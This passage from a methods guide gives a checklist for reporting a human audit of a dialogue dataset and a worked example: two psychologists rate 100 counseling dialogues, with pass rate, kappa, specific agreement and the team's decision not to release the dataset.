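|---|---|
| Dataset | Version, size, number of seed cases, and all filtering and repairs before the audit |
| Questions | The guideline, the exact wording, the line between pass and fail, and any critical questions |
| Sample | Number of dialogues, reason for that number, method of selection, and any weighting |
| Raters | Number, qualifications, training for the task, employer, and role in the project |
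| Conditions | Whether raters worked alone, and what they knew about the source and earlier checks |
| Result | Number of dialogues with each combination of ratings, the rule for combining them, and the pass rate with its interval |
| Agreement | Observed agreement, kappa and specific agreement, with intervals, for the same dialogues and before discussion |
| Disputes | How many there were, what they concerned, and who settled them |
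| Missed faults | Each rater's sensitivity on known failures, or a statement that nobody measured it |
| Decision | The rule for release, when the team set it, and what the audit did not cover |

A report of the running example could fit into one paragraph, with the questions and individual ratings in a supplement:

> After all filtering, a program randomly selected 100 of the 10,000 dialogues in version 1.0. Two psychologists with no other role in the project independently rated each dialogue pass or fail against the guideline. Both passed 85 dialogues, both failed 5, and each failed 5 that the other passed. The release plan, which the team wrote before the audit, required both psychologists to approve a dialogue, so the pass rate was 85% (95% interval 77% to 91%). Before discussion, observed agreement was 90% (83% to 94%) and Cohen's kappa was 0.44 (0.16 to 0.73). Specific agreement was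 0.94 for passes (0.90 to 0.97) and 0.50 for fails (0.26 to 0.74). After discussion, the psychologists agreed that seven of the ten disputed dialogues should fail. They still disagreed about the other three, in which the counselor gave a suicidal client a crisis line number without asking about immediate danger. The plan allowed at most eight failures in 100, so the team did not release the dataset. Nobody measured how many faults the psychologists missed, and a sample of this size would probably not include a fault that affects one dialogue in 1,000.
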